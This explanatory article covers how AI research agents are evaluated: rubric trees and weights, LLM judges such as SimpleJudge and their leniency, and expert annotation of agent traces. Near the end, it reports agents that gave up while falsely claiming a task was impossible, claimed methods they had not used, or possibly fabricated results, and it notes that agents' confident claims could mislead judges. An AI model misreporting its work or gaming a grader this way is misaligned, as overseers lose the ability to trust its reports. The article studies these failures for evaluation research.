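Result-match leaves make up only 7% of all leaves, but their share of the score depends on the weights in each tree. The largest tree has 1,815 execution leaves and 22 result-match leaves. In the small tree above, the two result-match leaves account for 44% of the final score.

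### Who writes the criteria

For each PaperBench paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric and revised it through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. When the author resolved an ambiguity in the paper, the team added the answer to the clarifications that agents receive. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

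A rubric and its clarifications took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. Writing these was the slowest part of building the benchmark, and the team found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 requests for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. It took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per request. The topics range from machine learning and history to consumer advice, and each request has a rubric of 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593. One person wrote each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them and worked with the first on revisions, and a third made a final independent check. The team calls these people experts, meaning people with a strong scientific or technical background working on familiar topics, not specialists in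 each subject.

The team did not let language models draft any criteria, because people who review a model's draft may stay too close to it.

ResearchRubrics uses a flat list of criteria instead of a tree. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark essential requirements, smaller positive weights mark desirable ones, and negative weights penalize errors that the writers expected. A grader marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights.

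Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a penalty of −4 points for a particular false claim. A report meets the first criterion, gets half credit for the second, misses the third and makes the false claim. It scores (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) / 10 = 25%. Without the false claim, it would have scored 65%.

Sharma and colleagues point out that a report that scores 60% could lack something essential or merely lack polish, so they also analyse failures on essential and optional criteria separately.

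### Two levels or three

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the "partially satisfied" mark was worth having. Nine experts marked 303 reports, and three language models marked them too. With three levels, the macro-averaged F1 between models and experts was only 0.53 to 0.57. When the team counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", the F1 rose to 0.72–0.76.

An invented example with 100 criteria gives similar figures:

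| Expert's mark | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Partial | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Not satisfied | 4 | 6 | 20 |

The F1 is 0.74 for "satisfied", 0.67 for "not satisfied" and 0.25 for "partial", an average of 0.55. Merging "partial" with "not satisfied" removes the 12 disagreements between them, and both remaining labels then have an F1 of 0.74.

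This comparison exaggerates the benefit of two levels. If the labels were equally common, random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, so part of the difference comes from the number of labels. Also, nobody marked the reports again on a two-level scale, and people who could only choose yes or no might have given some of the "partial" cases a yes.

However, the mark for partial credit did little to distinguish the three agents tested. They ranked in the same order under both schemes, and their scores were 6 to 8 points lower under the stricter one.

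Partial credit is the main reason for having a rubric, but it causes trouble when graders have to decide how much to give. Suppose a criterion requires a report to discuss a treatment's cost and side effects, and the report covers cost thoroughly but gives side effects half a sentence. Each grader has to decide whether that is "partial". If the rubric's writer splits the criterion in two, the report can still get half the credit, but the writer has decided how to divide it, once for every report. The half-sentence may still be hard to grade, but it now affects only one of the two criteria.

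Errors on separate criteria also tend to cancel out. Suppose a judge is wrong on a quarter of 26 equally weighted criteria, and its errors are independent and equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. The final score is typically off by about 10 percentage points. With 416 criteria, the average for a PaperBench rubric, the typical error falls to about 2.5 points. The errors of a consistently lenient judge don't cancel out, because they all raise the score.

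Finer scales can work if the writers define each level. *SA-Bench* (2026), which scores attempts to reproduce papers, uses five levels, and its judge's marks matched human assessments for about 87% of 200 claims. Most disagreements were about whether a method's core mechanism was incomplete (0.5) or missing (0.25). But the humans checked marks that the judge had already given, which usually produces more agreement than marking from scratch.

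The wording of the criteria can also affect agreement. In ResearchRubrics, adding short examples to the criteria raised two-level agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to shifts in meaning and emphasis. If the experts had marked the reports against the original wording, the judge was also applying somewhat different criteria from theirs.

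*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) supports the view that the damage came from changes in meaning. In a test on 72 reports, 24 of them correct, about 4% to 96% of the correct reports passed, depending on what the checks required. Presenting the same checks differently, or having a different model apply them, mostly changed the result by only a few points.

### Rubrics written by a model

Starace and colleagues tried to save labour by having models such as o1 write rubrics. The models were good at summarizing papers but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, and people found the long drafts hard to check. By 2026, other teams were using models to write entire rubrics.

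Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built a set of 310 tasks called Replica. In each task, an agent has an hour to reproduce one figure from a paper without seeing the original. The team wrote a short set of general instructions, sometimes called a meta-rubric, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it to write a rubric for each task. Every rubric covers the same five qualities:

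- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent worked honestly and followed its instructions

The judge gives each a score from 0 to 1, and the final score is their average.

The team withheld the original figures from the model that wrote the rubrics, to get criteria about the paper's claims rather than details such as an axis range. The team also instructed the model to reward a faithful smaller version of an experiment, since many of the originals would take more than an hour.

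To test the rubrics, Falck and colleagues compared a judge that used them with one that had the same general prompt for every task. They chose ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly, and 19 people with research training produced 76 rankings of six attempts each. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The judge with rubrics had a tau of 0.19 with the human rankings, compared with 0.15 for the other judge and 0.30 between two humans. This means the judge with rubrics put about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order as a human did, while two humans agreed on about 65%.

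These figures are low partly because the team picked disputed tasks. When the two judges disagreed about which of two attempts was better, the humans sided with the judge that used rubrics 63% of the time, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Two separate rankings by the judge with rubrics agreed with a tau of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the judge without them. So there is good evidence that these rubrics made the judge more consistent, but only weak evidence that they made it more accurate.

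*Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of using LLMs to write rubrics for grading reproductions of papers. With the best one, scores agreed with those from the reference rubrics almost as closely as the human baseline did. But the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, adapted poorly to a paper's field and tended to give high scores.

*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, found that generated rubrics covered 91% of 242 criteria that the software's maintainers had approved. The rubrics also contained 137 criteria that the maintainers had not written, of which 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. Experts often accepted the additions when they saw them. But if most submissions pass the routine checks, adding many of them raises every score and leaves less weight for the requirements that matter.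 This may be one cause of the high scores that Hong and colleagues found.

A model tends to write generic criteria when it has no examples. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that showing a model human-written rubrics for similar requests made its own rubrics more useful, although some of the criteria then overlapped.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 1,147 pairs of answers, gives the least favourable result for model-written rubrics. Replacing them with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). The pairs were deliberately hard to tell apart, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use.

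Expert rubrics are also an imperfect standard for these comparisons. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that the request did not ask for. A generated rubric that left out those facts would look worse in the comparison but might be fairer to the agent.

### Rubrics mined from expert reports

Another way to save labour is to infer experts' expectations from their existing writing. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions. The team grouped the reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and create value. A language model extracted the questions each report addressed and matched equivalent questions across reports of the same type, and a second model checked the matches. The team usually dropped questions that fewer than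 three reports addressed. A model then turned the passages that answered each remaining question into requirements and yes/no checks that did not mention a particular company or date.

One question for oil and gas producers is which verifiable strengths give a company an advantage over its competitors, and whether that advantage can last. The question came from 14 of 21 reports. It has nine checks, under which a report being graded must, for example, name competitors and compare them using the same measures. A report that uses an industry average instead gets no credit for that comparison.

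The collection lets Wang and colleagues measure how much a rubric depends on the expert behind it, which is usually hidden. The typical report covered only about half of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%. When the team graded agents only on the questions in one report per task, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points and the ranking of ten agents changed considerably (tau of 0.60 against the ranking from all the questions). A rubric written with a single expert may have the same weakness, although replicating a specific paper leaves less room for choice than writing a financial report.

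Mining captures what experts usually do, which is not always what matters most. The checks also test only whether an analysis is present, not whether its facts or reasoning are correct.

Evidence on the quality of these rubrics is also limited. Two language-model judges agreed well on the checks (kappa 0.71). The first author, a graduate student in finance, marked 300 checks without seeing the judges' decisions and agreed with them less (kappas 0.49 and 0.43). This sample included disproportionately many cases on which the judges disagreed, so the kappas are not directly comparable. The same author rated 78% of a sample of question matches faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% wrong.

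### Weights, overlapping criteria and unforeseen methods

Even a carefully written rubric contains choices that another expert could reasonably make differently. Starace and colleagues admit that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. They argue that somebody has to decide what matters in a replication, and that an author of the paper being replicated is well placed to do it.

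The weights are the most obvious of these choices. In the small tree, lowering the weight of the velocity result from 2 to 1 would raise the agent's score from 53% to 66%, with no change in its work. Wang and colleagues gave less common, more probing questions twice the weight of common ones. They set these weights before looking at the agents' results and later tried several alternatives. The leading agent stayed first under five other weightings, but a different agent led when only the common questions counted. Such a test takes almost no extra work once a judge has marked the criteria, and it shows which differences between agents depend on the weights.

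The number of criteria can act as a hidden weight. In a flat list with equal weights, splitting one requirement into five criteria makes it count five times as much. A tree avoids this because the five criteria share their parent's weight. RubricAtlas averages its checks within each question to avoid the same problem.

Even when a rubric is a tree, one mistake can lose marks in several places. In the example, the missing cosine makes the agent fail the distance condition, the star count and the velocity result, so it loses 47 points. Only 3 of those points are for the distance condition. PaperBench places later requirements after the ones they depend on, but does not record which depends on which. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could include a graph of these dependencies.

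Even with a graph, someone would have to decide how to grade the mistake. If only the first failure counted, the agent would score 97% without having reproduced either of the paper's results. That score might fairly measure how much of its code was right, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the replication had worked.

Methods that the rubric's writers did not foresee are harder to grade. An agent might estimate the distances to stars with a statistical model instead of dividing one by the parallax. This can be better astronomy, but it would probably change the star count and lose marks under the small tree. Taking off those marks can be justified in a replication, because the task is to repeat what the authors did, but it is much harder to justify when the agent is free to choose its own method.

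Designers have tried to leave room for such choices by making criteria less specific. Falck and colleagues hid the original figure from the model that wrote their rubrics, and Wang and colleagues specify which questions a report should analyse but not what it should conclude. Looser criteria risk leaving more to the judge's discretion. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found that rubrics written before scientists had seen any AI-generated papers addressed nearly all of their later criticisms, which is some evidence that experts can foresee most problems. But a rubric that anticipates every fault can still fail a sound method that its writers never considered.

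## Letting a language model apply the rubric

Grading a run with a long rubric can take longer than the run itself. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench paper, so they built an LLM judge, SimpleJudge, to do the grading.

### How SimpleJudge marks one criterion

SimpleJudge grades the leaves of a rubric one at a time. For a leaf about code or execution, a program first collects the source code, documentation and configuration files. For a leaf about results, it collects the documentation and any text files that might contain tables of results, but only if the reproduction script created or changed those text files. This restriction excludes numbers that the agent saved before the script ran.

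If the files are too long for the judge model to read at once, it first gets the paper, the criterion and a list of file names, and ranks the files by relevance. It has not yet seen the files' contents, so it relies on their names and folders. A program then loads the files in that order until it reaches ten files or the model's input limit.

The judge then reads the paper, the author's clarifications, the selected files, the preceding criteria for context and the one criterion it has to mark. For leaves about execution and results, it also gets the script's log. It answers in three parts:

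1. **Expectations:** what the paper requires and what a correct solution would look like.
2. **Reality:** what the files contain and how this compares with the expectations.
3. **Score:** 0 or 1, with a reason.

The judge is prompted to be strict, to assess only what the criterion covers and to treat anything missing as a failure. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from the judge's answer.

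For the distance condition in the star count, the judge might write under "Expectations" that the code should multiply 1/parallax by cos(b) before comparing it with 0.25. It would then give a 0 because the script compares 1/parallax directly. Stating the requirement first probably makes the judge less likely to accept code just because it looks reasonable.

The same procedure can also fail correct work. Suppose the agent put the cosine in a helper file called "tools.py", and the ranking left that file out. The judge would see a call to a function whose code it could not read and, following its instructions, would mark the condition as not met.

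The judge model receives the paper and files again for every leaf, which adds to the cost of grading. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading one submission took about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 per leaf, and cost about $66. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour.

### How often SimpleJudge was right

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of attempts at five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. People had graded each attempt leaf by leaf. The table gives F1 scores for four of the judge models and for random guessing.

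| Judge model | All leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini, which did almost as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. Its accuracy was also 0.83, so about one verdict in six was wrong.

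Every model did best on result-match leaves. Starace and colleagues don't explain why, but these leaves are the closest to exact-match grading, since the judge has to find a number or a trend in the output and compare it with the one in the paper. Even GPT-4o mini, which was barely better than guessing on execution leaves, did fairly well on them.

A code-development leaf is harder to grade, because the judge has to work out what a program would do without running it. It may need to follow a variable through several files, or recognize that an unusual piece of code is equivalent to the paper's formula. Execution leaves are between the two in difficulty, because the judge can see from the log whether something ran but still has to connect the log to the code.

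The agents earned most of their credit on the code development leaves, where the judge was least reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on code development, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on result match. The judge's errors on code therefore affected the published scores far more than its high accuracy on results did.

JudgeEval is also small, and its attempts may not resemble the work of agents, because people wrote them from scratch or adapted the original authors' code. An agent may write confident comments and claim in a document that everything works, which could mislead a judge. Starace and colleagues recommend testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

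The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

### Fewer and larger questions

Starace and colleagues also tried to save money by asking the judge fewer questions. They cut the rubric tree at a chosen level and joined the text below each cut into one long criterion, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for one submission.

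| Criteria the judge had to score | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 361 (the full rubric) | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.93 |

With 30 criteria, grading cost about a tenth as much and the score rose by only 5 percentage points. This result is promising, but it comes from one attempt at one paper, and the team saw unsatisfactory results in other cases. The 0.25 also came from the judge itself, using the full rubric, so a score close to it is not necessarily correct.

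In the bottom row, the single criterion contained the text of the whole rubric, yet the judge gave 93% to work that had earned 25% when it checked the requirements separately. A judge that answers one broad question, without having to rule on each requirement, can apparently miss many failures.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026). They compared five ways of using a language model to apply a rubric. The simplest put the whole rubric into one prompt and asked for one score. Another asked about each item separately and added up the answers. The other three had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, break it into weighted sub-criteria, or optimize the prompt.

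The team compared the scores with those of human experts on 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to biology questions and 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. They measured error as the average distance from the expert's score, divided by the length of the scale.

The single prompt was usually the most accurate or close to it. On the agents' logs, which experts scored from 0 to 6, GPT-4.1's error was 3.8% (about a quarter of a point) with the single prompt and 8.6% (about half a point) with separate questions.

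Smaller models sometimes graded more accurately when they marked one rubric item at a time. On the biology answers, this reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12% to 14%. Most of the differences on this set were within the margin of error.

More elaborate rubrics could make grading much less accurate. When a model rewrote the rubric for harmful responses, GPT-4.1's error rose from 10% to 44%. Sharma and colleagues found a similar effect when a model expanded the criteria in ResearchRubrics.

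The RAND results do not show that PaperBench should use a single prompt. The biology rubrics had at most 22 items, compared with hundreds in a typical PaperBench rubric, and the graded work was much shorter than a code repository. Dev and colleagues also measured only the final score. A judge can get the total roughly right while giving credit for the wrong items, which matters if the evaluator wants to know what failed.

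The two studies are easier to reconcile if the best size for a rubric question depends on the judge. Starace and colleagues predicted that more reliable judges would not need rubrics to be divided as finely, and the contrast between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku fits that prediction. But the RAND team tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so its advice may not apply to the judges evaluators would choose today.

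The team also asked non-experts to grade the essays and the biology answers, with only three graders for each task. GPT-4.1's grades were closer to the experts' than the non-experts' grades were, by 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on the biology answers, but only the difference on the essays was statistically significant. No non-experts graded the agents' logs.

### Newer judges on written work

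*Idea2Plan* tested newer models on an easier task. Each model read a research plan and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether the plan discussed how someone might misuse the method. Two people graded the same 30 plans, and a third settled their disagreements.

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with an F1 of 0.937. The benchmark's main results used the cheaper o4-mini, which had an F1 of 0.887. The judges' leniency varied widely. GPT-5-mini passed 97% of the items that people had passed, but about 26% of its passes were wrong, compared with about 8% of GPT-5's.

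The score rose from 0.83 in JudgeEval to 0.937 here partly because the grading task was easier. The judges had to read a plan a few pages long, not work out what a program would do, and many of the questions were only about whether the plan mentioned something.

The two human graders agreed with each other 88.4% of the time, and a third person settled their disagreements. If the third person sided with each grader equally often, each would have matched the final answers about 94% of the time. o4-mini matched them 89.6% of the time, so on that assumption it made nearly twice as many errors as a typical human grader. This comparison favours the humans, because their own answers helped to set the standard.

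*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It used two models to grade reports from three research agents. The reports answered 65 questions about AI research, with a total of 931 yes/no criteria of varying weight. The table shows the average share of the available credit that each agent received.

| Agent | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
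|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash scored them 0.103 higher on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Gemini gave the second-best agent a higher score than Claude gave the best one, so comparing scores from different judges could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the agents.

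The matching order is also limited evidence that the judges agree. The first agent's lead over the second was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). On individual questions, the judges put all three agents in the same order only 15 times out of 65, compared with about 11 for two random orderings.

The two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. In three-quarters of their 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash passed the report and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it. They disagreed on 28% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. No human marked these reports for the comparison, so we cannot tell from it whether Gemini 3 Flash was too lenient or Claude Sonnet 4.5 too strict.

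### Which experts to compare a judge with

Human marks would not have fully settled the matter either, because the result depends on who does the marking and what they have to decide. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using a benchmark of reports on computer science questions. An LLM judge scores each report on how fully it covers the question, how relevant its paragraphs are and, with two measures, how well its citations support its claims.

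Five experts compared pairs of reports from six research agents, with two experts judging each pair. The two experts agreed on which report was better, or on a tie, 55.0% of the time. The judge's overall score agreed with an expert's preference 51.6% of the time, so the judge agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other. Neither rate is high, partly because several agents were of similar quality and partly because a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement.

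A judge's agreement with experts can depend more on the question the experts answer than on the judge's skill. In a smaller test, the judge's coverage score matched experts' overall preferences for 25% of pairs. When the same experts rated coverage directly, the match rose to 58%, although the reports and the judge's scores had not changed. An overall preference is a poor test of a coverage score because an expert may prefer a report for its citations or clarity.

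Even a direct comparison can mislead if the experts and the judge assess different claims. Hwang and colleagues first let the experts and the judge each choose which claims to check for citations. When they repeated the test with the same claims for both, agreement rose to 69% on whether claims had enough support and 75% on whether individual citations were relevant. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

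Hwang and colleagues also varied how well the experts knew the subject. In one test, the experts chose questions in or near their own field, and agreement with the judge was 66.7%. In the other, they wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and agreement was 58.7%. The team concludes that the judge is a better substitute for a general researcher than for a deep specialist.

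That is plausible but far from proven. The tests had only 60 and 75 pairs, so a gap of 8 percentage points could easily be chance. The questions also differed between the tests, and the team had to replace one of the agents. On relevance, the specialists actually agreed with the judge more often (55% against 43%).

In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues showed the experts cases where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasons. The experts switched to the judge's answer more often on questions near their field than on their own questions, where they tended to call the disagreement subjective. This is a problem for studies like *SA-Bench*, in which people review marks that a judge has already given, because reviewers who are not true specialists may accept marks they would not have given themselves.

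### Judging research without a rubric

A judge with a rubric doesn't have to decide what makes research good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research, without a rubric, and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred.

To get reliable answers, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They also kept only the judgements the researchers were very confident in, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that human researchers would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with the researchers on 60% of them.

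Guessing would give 50%, so the model beat guessing by little more than a third as much as humans did. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even that result might be partly luck.

The human and model figures might both rise with more effort. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model wrote little and could not search the web. But keeping only confident judgements probably made the pairs easier than a typical choice between proposals.

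Researchers' preferences are also an uncertain guide to which project would turn out better. *TastyBench*, an early research update, instead tested whether frontier models could predict from summaries how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did poorly, but the update warns that citations are probably a flawed measure of quality.

Model judges came fairly close to the human graders when applying rubrics in *Idea2Plan*. They fell much further behind people in *TASTE*, even after allowing for its harder question, on which people also agreed with each other less often. Much of the expertise in rubric grading comes from whoever wrote the rubric, so a model may be able to check whether a study used the right control group even if it can't tell which of two projects is more promising.

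### Leniency, self-preference and variation between runs

Leniency is the model judges' most consistent fault in these studies, although the rubric sometimes causes it. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark university students' chemistry answers. One criterion gave credit for partly explaining a relationship between two kinds of energy. On that criterion, the model agreed with the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit that they withheld.

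One criterion covered a partial explanation, and a separate one, worth twice as much, covered a full explanation. The human graders probably treated the two as alternatives, but the judge marked each one on its own, and a full explanation contains a partial one. Changing the wording of the first criterion to "partly but not fully" might have prevented many of these errors.

Evaluators can also reduce leniency by making the judge cite evidence before it gives a verdict, as SimpleJudge does, and by testing it on work with known faults. Leniency changes the ranking of agents only if the judge is more lenient with some than with others. Gemini 3 Flash gave 4 to 15 percentage points of extra credit, depending on the agent, and differences that large can change the order of two similar agents.

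Self-preference means a judge favours work from its own model or a related one. It is easy to confuse with general leniency. Suppose human graders give agents A and B 60% each, while a judge based on the same model as A gives A 72% and B 65%. The judge scores B 5 points higher than the human graders do, and A 12 points higher. The extra 7 points for A may be self-preference.

Neither PaperBench nor Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of two judges shows an obvious case of self-preference, where a judge favors its own model or one from the same company. In PaperBench's main experiment, the judge was o3-mini, and the agent based on o3-mini scored 2.6%, the lowest of six models. In the comparison, the Gemini judge put Google's agent first, but by a smaller margin than the Claude judge did. Neither study tested for self-preference directly, so these results do not rule it out. A specific criterion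 probably leaves less room for it than a general question about quality.

The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the agent. When agents from many companies compete, evaluators can use judges from several of them and see whether the ranking changes. Hiding the agent's name may also help, though the judge could still favour a familiar writing style.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time, removes most of this variation, but the judge can still be consistently wrong. Many reasoning models do not support this setting, which is one reason Dev and colleagues left them out.

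Another remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge cuts the error rate almost in half. But if the judge misapplies the criterion in the same way each time, the majority is wrong as often as a single verdict.

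Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that models often repeat the same errors from run to run. They tested three models on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Taking the majority verdict of three or five runs raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by about 1 percentage point at most and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by at least 2 points. A panel of all three models was less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash alone (57.1% against 60.4%), because the weaker models could outvote it.

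The team also tested shuffling the order of the options, because some judges favour certain positions, and giving the judges examples with correct marks. Compared with a bare prompt, the full set of precautions raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, and by almost nothing for the much weaker LLaMA 3.1 8B. The small differences are uncertain because the team ran each version only once and a language model had written both the conversations and the reference marks.

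The choice of judge model mattered far more. With the same precautions, accuracy was 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 51.0% for GPT-5.4 nano and 19.4% for LLaMA 3.1 8B. An evaluator with a limited budget would probably gain more from one strong judge than from several weak ones.

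## Experts reading and annotating traces

Even an accurate LLM judge grades only the items in the rubric. An expert who reads the trace can object to any step, including one that nobody expected to go wrong, but the grade then depends on what one person notices in a long trace.

### From a pile of traces to a list of failures

Researchers who want to know how often agents make errors have to read successful runs as well as failed ones, because successful runs contain errors too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, sets out a protocol for this kind of reading. The researchers fix their definitions before drawing a sample of 60 traces that covers every type of task, both successful and failed runs, and every score level. Two experts label each trace independently and quote the message or tool call that supports each label.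 They cannot see which agent produced the trace or the automatic grader's result.

Researchers also have to decide how finely to label a trace. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one label for the whole run would be too coarse. A coordinating agent had to answer a factual question by sending smaller questions to two workers. It asked one worker twice for notable American character actors, and after eight rounds of searching had only Charlie Chaplin and Marlon Brando, neither useful. It then asked who owned KWPW and got the name Bill McCutcheon. When it asked whether McCutcheon was an actor, the worker wrote "software engineer" in its reasoning but answered "yes". The final answer was correct, so researchers using a single label would mark the run as a success, even though the worker's reasoning in the only check contradicted that answer.

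The Annotrace tool splits a trace into steps and lets a reader answer the same questions about each one. A language model can suggest the questions and draft the answers, which saves time but carries the same risk as having people review an LLM judge's marks.

Readers can also work backwards. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, they start from the failed test, find the step that produced the error and ask which earlier decision led to it. They stop when the earlier steps contain no error. In the star-count example, a reader would trace the wrong count to the filter, then to the distance formula that is missing its cosine, and perhaps to the passage where the agent read about a sphere.

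Some researchers collect open comments and then sort them into types of failure, while others give readers a fixed list of labels from the start. Open comments can describe anything, but they can't be counted until someone decides which ones describe the same fault. Fixed labels are easy to count but may not cover an unexpected fault. Both methods need a second reader to show how much the results depend on who reads the traces.

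### Ten authors read attempts at their own papers

Ye and colleagues matched readers to subjects about as closely as possible. Ten authors of papers in ReplicationBench each read traces from three models attempting their own work. Authors with more than one paper in the benchmark read the traces for the one with the highest scores. Besides writing comments, they filled in three scales:

- **Intent interpretation (1–5):** did the agent understand the goal, the inputs and what would count as success?
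- **Quality of execution (1–5):** was its reasoning coherent and its implementation correct?
- **Hacking or cheating (1–4):** did it guess, fabricate results or use workarounds? A higher score means less cheating.

| Model | Intent | Execution | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.26 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.03 | 3.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.08 | 2.81 | 3.51 |

All three models did better on intent than on execution, which suggests that they understood the tasks better than they carried them out. Their ranking on execution matches their ranking by automatic score.

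The execution scores look generous next to those automatic scores of 15% to 19%. A 3 means the work is solid overall and "the solution basically works". The choice of papers probably raised the averages a little, and the experts could also give credit for a sound attempt that ended in the wrong number.

Each author read traces from all three models, so a strict author lowered every model's score and did not favour one over another. But there were only ten authors. If the difference between two models typically varies by about one point from author to author, the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.7 points. Claude's lead on intent is larger than that, but none of the gaps in execution are.

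The averages also give a rough idea of how often the experts suspected cheating. The overall mean on that scale is 3.65 out of 4. If the experts gave only whole numbers, each imperfect score was 1 to 3 points below the maximum, so between 65% and 88% of the ratings were 4s. Ye says in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* that the expert round took place relatively early in the project, so cheating may have been rarer in the final runs.

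These scales are themselves a short rubric, so annotation is not sharply distinct from rubric grading. They differ in who supplies the details. A PaperBench rubric specifies what correct code for a particular paper must do, while the execution scale uses the same words for every paper, so the reader has to decide what "correct" means.

### Three types of failure

Ye and colleagues sorted the experts' comments into three types of failure.

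The first was a lack of persistence. Agents, especially o3 and o4-mini, often stopped early and blamed limited computing resources or said a task was impossible when it was not. Some claimed to have used a method they had not used. One expert complained that the agent had skipped a fit and "estimated via visual inspection". Another agent gave up because it couldn't find a value in the dataset, when it should have inferred it from several explanations in the paper.

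Agents also made conceptual and procedural errors. They left out steps that required advanced subject knowledge, or replaced the paper's method with a simpler one even when the instructions gave the full procedure.

The remaining failures were technical. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not write code efficient enough to process the large files from a cosmological simulation. Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop, calling the Python tool more than ten times without giving it any code to run.

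A programmer who knows no astrophysics could spot that loop, and probably many of the early exits. The main reason to pay for a specialist is to catch the conceptual errors. Ye and colleagues published two annotated traces that contain such errors.

### A component that the agent never looked for

One ReplicationBench paper studies winds and flows of gas in galaxies. The gas emits light at particular wavelengths, which appear as lines in a galaxy's spectrum. The paper models each line as the sum of two Gaussians (bell curves), one narrow and one broad, to measure the gas that produces the broad one.

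Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the first task fairly well. It fitted both components to two hydrogen lines, H-alpha and H-beta, and set the variable "has_broad" to false only when it did not detect the broad component.

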